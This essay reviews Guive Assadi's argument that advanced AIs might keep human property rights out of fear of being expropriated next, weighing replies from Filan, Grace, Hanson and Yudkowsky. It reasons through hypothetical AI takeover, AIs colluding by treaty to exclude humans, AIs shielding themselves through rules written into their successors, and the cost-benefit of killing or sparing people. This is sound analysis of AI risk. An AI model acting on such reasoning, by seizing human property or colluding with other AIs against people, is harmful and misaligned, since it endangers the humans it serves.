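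Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. They predict that humans would end up with nearly all the power, though they can't say when or how. This is a fair warning about laws that give property to owners who can't defend it. But humans, unlike mice, can understand a law and protest when someone breaks it, and Assadi's case for including humans relies on that difference.

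### Three other focal points

Guive Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon existing property rights if they could gain more by settling on another rule than they would lose by switching. Assadi's essay discusses three alternatives: property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or only for AIs.

Property for a single superintelligence requires one AI to outgrow the rest of the world before anyone can respond. Assadi thinks this is unlikely for the same reasons he doubts a software intelligence explosion.

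A rule that covers only superhuman coordinators has a less obvious boundary. Assadi expects gradual development to produce many kinds of AI with different levels of skill, so an AI that barely qualifies would have to worry that the others might later raise the standard. He adds that unequal skill rarely leads to robbery under a shared legal system. In his example, a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his stock. The example is less reassuring for humans because Amazon and the seller are both subject to a government stronger than either, and humans would need some group of AIs to fill that role.

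The most serious alternative is a norm that protects only AIs' property, because the line between AIs and humans is easy to see and no AI risks becoming human. Assadi replies that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideologies or from groups carrying out threats they had prepared as deterrents. Gradual development would also put humans and AIs in the same firms and institutions, so conflicts might be between mixed groups rather than between humans and AIs. A reader of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else but don't think of themselves as a side.

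Assadi warns that people could create the dangerous line themselves by denying AIs any rights. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing, as in 1804, when Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the massacre of the French who remained there. Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

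Mixed firms protect humans best while humans contribute something to them. Once humans only collect dividends, their AI partners could keep the firm and divide the humans' shares among themselves. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal incentives will still restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power, and the same doubt applies here. The AIs wouldn't have to unite against humans, since rival groups could each rob the humans within reach.

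The best argument against a rule that covers only AIs is that the definition of "AI" might change. Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller initially supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, as he understood the term. He turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. "AI" could become an equally disputed category if there were uploaded humans, or minds that were part brain and part machine. An AI near the boundary of the category would then have reason to fear the rule, but one that was plainly a machine would have much less reason to.

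### Ants, pigs and new ways to coordinate

Assadi borrows AI researcher Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if people could explain the job and the wages to them. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they don't face this barrier. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein base a separate argument for peace on trade between humans and AIs. Assadi's argument doesn't require such trade.

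On AXRP, Filan suggested that advanced AIs might have a way of coordinating as far beyond humans as contracts are beyond ants. One possibility is to simulate a potential partner accurately. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to run them through a thousand scenarios to see whether they would defraud him.

Assadi gave four replies. The leap might never happen. If it did, it might not matter between parties already under the same property law, as with Amazon and the ice cream seller. Some AIs might fail to make the leap and fear that they would be next. Humans might also be able to take part, for instance by letting others simulate uploaded copies of their brains. Filan thought this would cost much more than simulating an AI. Assadi answered that the extra cost might stop AIs from employing humans but would not justify robbing them when so much capital was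 at stake.

The AIs that miss the leap are humans' best protection here, because they are in the same position as humans and may still do useful work. Filan thought it would be an odd coincidence if exactly one leap remained, so AIs that had made the next leap might fear those that would make the one after. But the leaps would eventually run out, and then the only threat left would be a strike by weaker AIs.

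Filan also asked why people kill pigs if sparing the weak is such a good investment. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a norm against killing either, and that most people have never wondered how a future AI might judge them. He also said he might reconsider his own diet. An AI, by contrast, would certainly know that later AIs were coming. The first reply doesn't help much, because the precedent argument concerns how the strong behave, regardless of how their victims behave. The second is better, but people who work on AI risk have thought about stronger successors for years, and most of them are not vegetarian, although Filan believed that more of them are than usual. Many of them presumably think they are likely to face a stronger AI but doubt that it would treat them better for having spared pigs. An AI could likewise doubt that its successors would treat it better for having spared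 humans.

### Tasmania and other conquests

Assadi says that conquerors rarely take everything. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because people already obeyed them, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the people instead. But these conquerors wanted taxes, labour or obedience from the people they conquered, so their restraint is weak evidence of how people with nothing to offer except property would be treated.

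Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago. By his account, its small population gradually lost many technologies and had no central authority that could negotiate when Europeans arrived around 1800. Colonists and small bands of Tasmanians killed each other in scattered fights. The Europeans later moved the few remaining Tasmanians to a penal colony, where they died out, though some people of mixed descent survive.

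Assadi thought this case differed from a gradual rise of AI because the gap in capability was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan pointed out that the gap between AIs and humans will presumably become just as large one day. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

A shared property system gives AIs something to lose only if taking human property endangers the rest of the system. The colonists' conduct in Tasmania did not stop British owners from trusting one another's property rights. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming, and they still lost their land.

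The norm could also stop an AI from taking everything humans own without stopping it from taking most of it. Assadi contrasts Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which aimed to acquire most of the tribes' land through partly coerced sales and leave them enough for modern farms. He suggests they might have needed only a tenth of their land. He considers Jefferson's policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. An AI that took most of what humans own could still have a reputation for never taking everything.

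### Whether law would restrain AIs for the same reasons

Grace has also asked whether law restrains the strong for reasons that would carry over to AIs. Two probably would. One is that people planning to rob a minority have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting them, and everyone they approach risks punishment for joining. The other is Hanson's slippery slope, the fear that one robbery will lead to another. But people also hold back out of compassion, or because they copy those around them, and AIs may do neither.

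Hated minorities provide a rough test of whether law does more than express sympathy, because few people would feel bad about robbing them. Grace's impression was that such groups suffer badly, but usually less than they would without law. That is some evidence that law does do more, although it is hard to observe how the same people would have fared without it.

How hard it is to recruit a majority depends on how many independent parties there are. If three AIs hold as much power as everyone else combined, they can arrange a robbery in one conversation. A million copies of one model may count as a single party. Mutual inspection could help plotters identify an informer, but it could also help others discover the plot.

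*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, argued that people value law partly because they can process only so much information, are prone to bias, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers without rules. Agents without these limits have less reason to value law. This probably overstates how much law depends on these limits, because perfectly rational AIs would still face commitment problems. They would want some law among themselves, but that law need not include humans.

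Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that modern peace between distant peoples relies more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on empathy. This supports the view that AIs without human feelings could keep the peace. It also suggests that the peace would cover parties that can make commitments and that others need to monitor, so a harmless human population might not be worth the effort of including.

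Grace argued that if the victims clearly differ from everyone else, robbing them looks like a special case, so others are less afraid of being next and the precedent effect weakens. Grace therefore thought humans would be safer in a society with many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, and that separate laws for humans and robots would be a terrible idea.

### Writing the line into a successor

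The fear of being next requires uncertainty about who will be targeted. Niemöller had no control over whom the regime would persecute, but an AI that designs its successor can try to protect itself by giving the successor a rule, such as "take nothing from the machine that built you". If the successor obeys, the AI is safe whatever it did to humans. If the successor ignores the rule, its training has gone wrong, and the same fault may have removed any interest in precedent. Robbing humans therefore doesn't add much to the AI's danger in either case.

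The fear of being robbed next can work better between lineages than within one, because an AI can't write rules into a rival's successors. If five lineages rob humans together, each has to consider that the other four might rob it next, since identifying who made a machine is about as easy as identifying whether something is a machine. But the five could also sign a treaty that protects each of them by name and leaves humans out.

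One counter-argument is that a broad rule might survive errors in transmission better than a rule naming one AI. If a successor mislearns "spare all weaker agents" as "spare all weaker machines", the old AI is still safe. With the narrow rule, a slight error about which machine to protect could leave the old AI unprotected. Suppose the narrow rule has a 2 percent chance of failing in each generation and the broad rule has a 0.5 percent chance. After 50 generations, the chance that the rule still protects the AI is 36 percent for the narrow rule and 78 percent for the broad one.

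The same example shows why the counter-argument is weak. "Spare all weaker machines" protects the AI just as well, so the AI could choose that rule from the start. That rule might even be more reliable, because one that includes humans but not hens has another boundary to get wrong. The AI could also rob humans first and then teach its successors to spare everyone. This is risky only if successors learn from its actions as well as its instructions. Systems that learn from examples could do so, but the AI would choose the examples.

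Nobody knows whether including humans would make such a rule more durable. If it did, even a small improvement might be worth having, because sparing humans could take very few resources.

### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollar fortune is 77 dollars, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send a stranger 77 dollars merely because he can afford it. If the precedent argument is right, however, the AI would get something in return. If the payment reduced Arnault's chance of losing his whole fortune by one in a billion, it would be worth 170 dollars to him.

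Suppose an AI has resources worth a trillion units, so leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up about 450 units. Its exposure is 1 percent, its discount factor is 0.95, and a hostile superior would take everything it has. If sparing humans raises the chance that the superior spares the AI by one in a million, sparing them is worth 9,500 units to the AI, about twenty times what it gives up.

The AI could use the 450 units to test its successor instead. If that reduced its exposure from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent, it could gain up to 950,000 units, a hundred times as much as it would gain from sparing humans. But it can do both, and sparing humans would still gain it almost 9,500 units after the testing. In this example, sparing them becomes pointless only if other safeguards reduce exposure below about 0.05 percent. A dominant AI with reliable control of its successors might well achieve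 that.

Living humans could also be dangerous to the AI. Filan thought an early AI would probably kill people mainly because they might interfere with it or build another AI with different goals. If leaving humans free raised the AI's risk by one in a hundred million, that would cancel the entire benefit of 9,500 units. The AI could reduce this danger without killing anyone by taking people's computers and watching what they built.

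An AI would also give up much less by leaving humans their sunlight than by leaving them their property. Assadi observed on AXRP that most of the matter people control isn't in their bodies, so an AI loses far less by sparing their lives than by respecting what they own. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one in a trillion. If humans owned a hundredth as much as the AI in the example, taking their property would bring it 10 billion units. A benefit of 9,500 units would be enough to protect humans' sunlight but not their property.

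Even keeping humans alive may take a lot of resources at first. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes AIs in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow down. In such a race, an AI that tried to keep humans alive might have to give up a substantial fraction of its resources, and it could then lose to a rival that made no such effort.

The figure of one in a million is also only an assumption. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res) rejects the idea that decision theory gives a superintelligence reason to leave humans even a few stars. A later agent might think less of an AI that had spent resources on humans for no clear purpose. With an expected effect this small, the AI would struggle to tell whether sparing humans made it safer at all.
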